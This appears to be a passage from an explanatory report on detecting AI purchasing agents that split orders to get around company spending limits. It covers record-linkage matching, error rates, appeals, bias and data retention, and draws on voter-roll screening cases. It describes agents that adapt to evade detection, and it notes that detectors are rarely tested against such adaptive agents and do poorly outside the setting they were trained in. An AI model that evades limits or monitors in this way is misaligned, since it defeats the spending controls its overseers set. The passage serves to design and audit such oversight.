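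A tool can be accurate enough to prompt a check but not to justify a refusal. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) covers a report on a US government program that looks for possible noncitizens among registered voters. Of the people the program flagged, 22% turned out to be citizens. The report found the program valuable as an initial screen despite its flaws, according to *Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026). A 22% error rate might be acceptable for sending a letter that asks for documents, but cancelling registrations on that basis would remove many eligible voters.

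### Agents that adapt

Record linkage usually deals with accidental errors, such as misspelled names. If an agent evading a limit changes its behaviour in response to the system, the old values of m no longer apply. In the worked example, if the two orders are more than an hour apart, the probability that they are the same task falls from 84% to 11%.

The company could count close timing as evidence for a match without counting a long gap as evidence against one. The probability of a match would then be 28%, well above the 5% threshold for adding up orders, but more unrelated orders would also exceed the threshold. The company should therefore give most of the weight to signals that an agent can't easily change, such as the delivery address or the purchase request.

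There is little evidence on how well agent detectors work against attackers who adapt. Only one of the 11 evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined included such attackers, and their own experiments included none. They also found that detectors may not work outside the setting in which they were trained. None of the detectors they trained on one benchmark did better than chance on another, even though one of the designs was nearly perfect when trained and tested on the second benchmark.

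A company should therefore estimate m and u from its own orders and repeat this when agents get new tools. The sample should include randomly chosen orders that the system didn't flag. If reviewers see only flagged orders, they will never see the splits the system misses, and an agent that evades the system will make it look more accurate.

### Appeals and records

An employee whose order the system delays or refuses should be able to see which earlier orders it was matched to and why. Someone who didn't make the original decision should hear any appeal. If the appeal succeeds, the system should store a veto against matching those orders. Otherwise, a later chain of matches could join them again.

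The number of appeals is a poor measure of accuracy because people may not contest a mistake if doing so takes too much time or money, as with the bank account seizures described earlier. Mistakes can also affect some groups more than others. Binette and Steorts describe a Georgia law under which a typing error or a different spelling could put a voter's registration on hold, and cite research showing that it could mainly affect non-white voters. A company could check whether its system delays some departments or suppliers more often than others, for instance because suppliers' foreign names have several spellings.

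Keeping records for longer helps the system find splits spread over time but also produces more coincidental matches. With the values in the first table, an unrelated order has a 0.2% chance of matching on both payee and amount (0.02 × 0.1). A new order would therefore match about one of 500 unrelated stored orders, or about 12 of 6,000. The retention period should depend on the limit being enforced. For an approval rule, for example, the system should keep a purchase's orders while the purchase request is open and for as long as someone can appeal.

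Binette and Steorts warn that linking records is fundamentally at odds with privacy, because combining sources reveals more about people. Removing names may not be enough. In one case they describe, researchers used public voter records to identify people in an anonymised health insurance dataset. A company can reduce this risk by deleting the agents' conversations early and keeping only the payee, amount, purchase request and decision. For a spending limit, it can eventually delete the individual orders from the matching system too, since enforcing the limit requires only their total.
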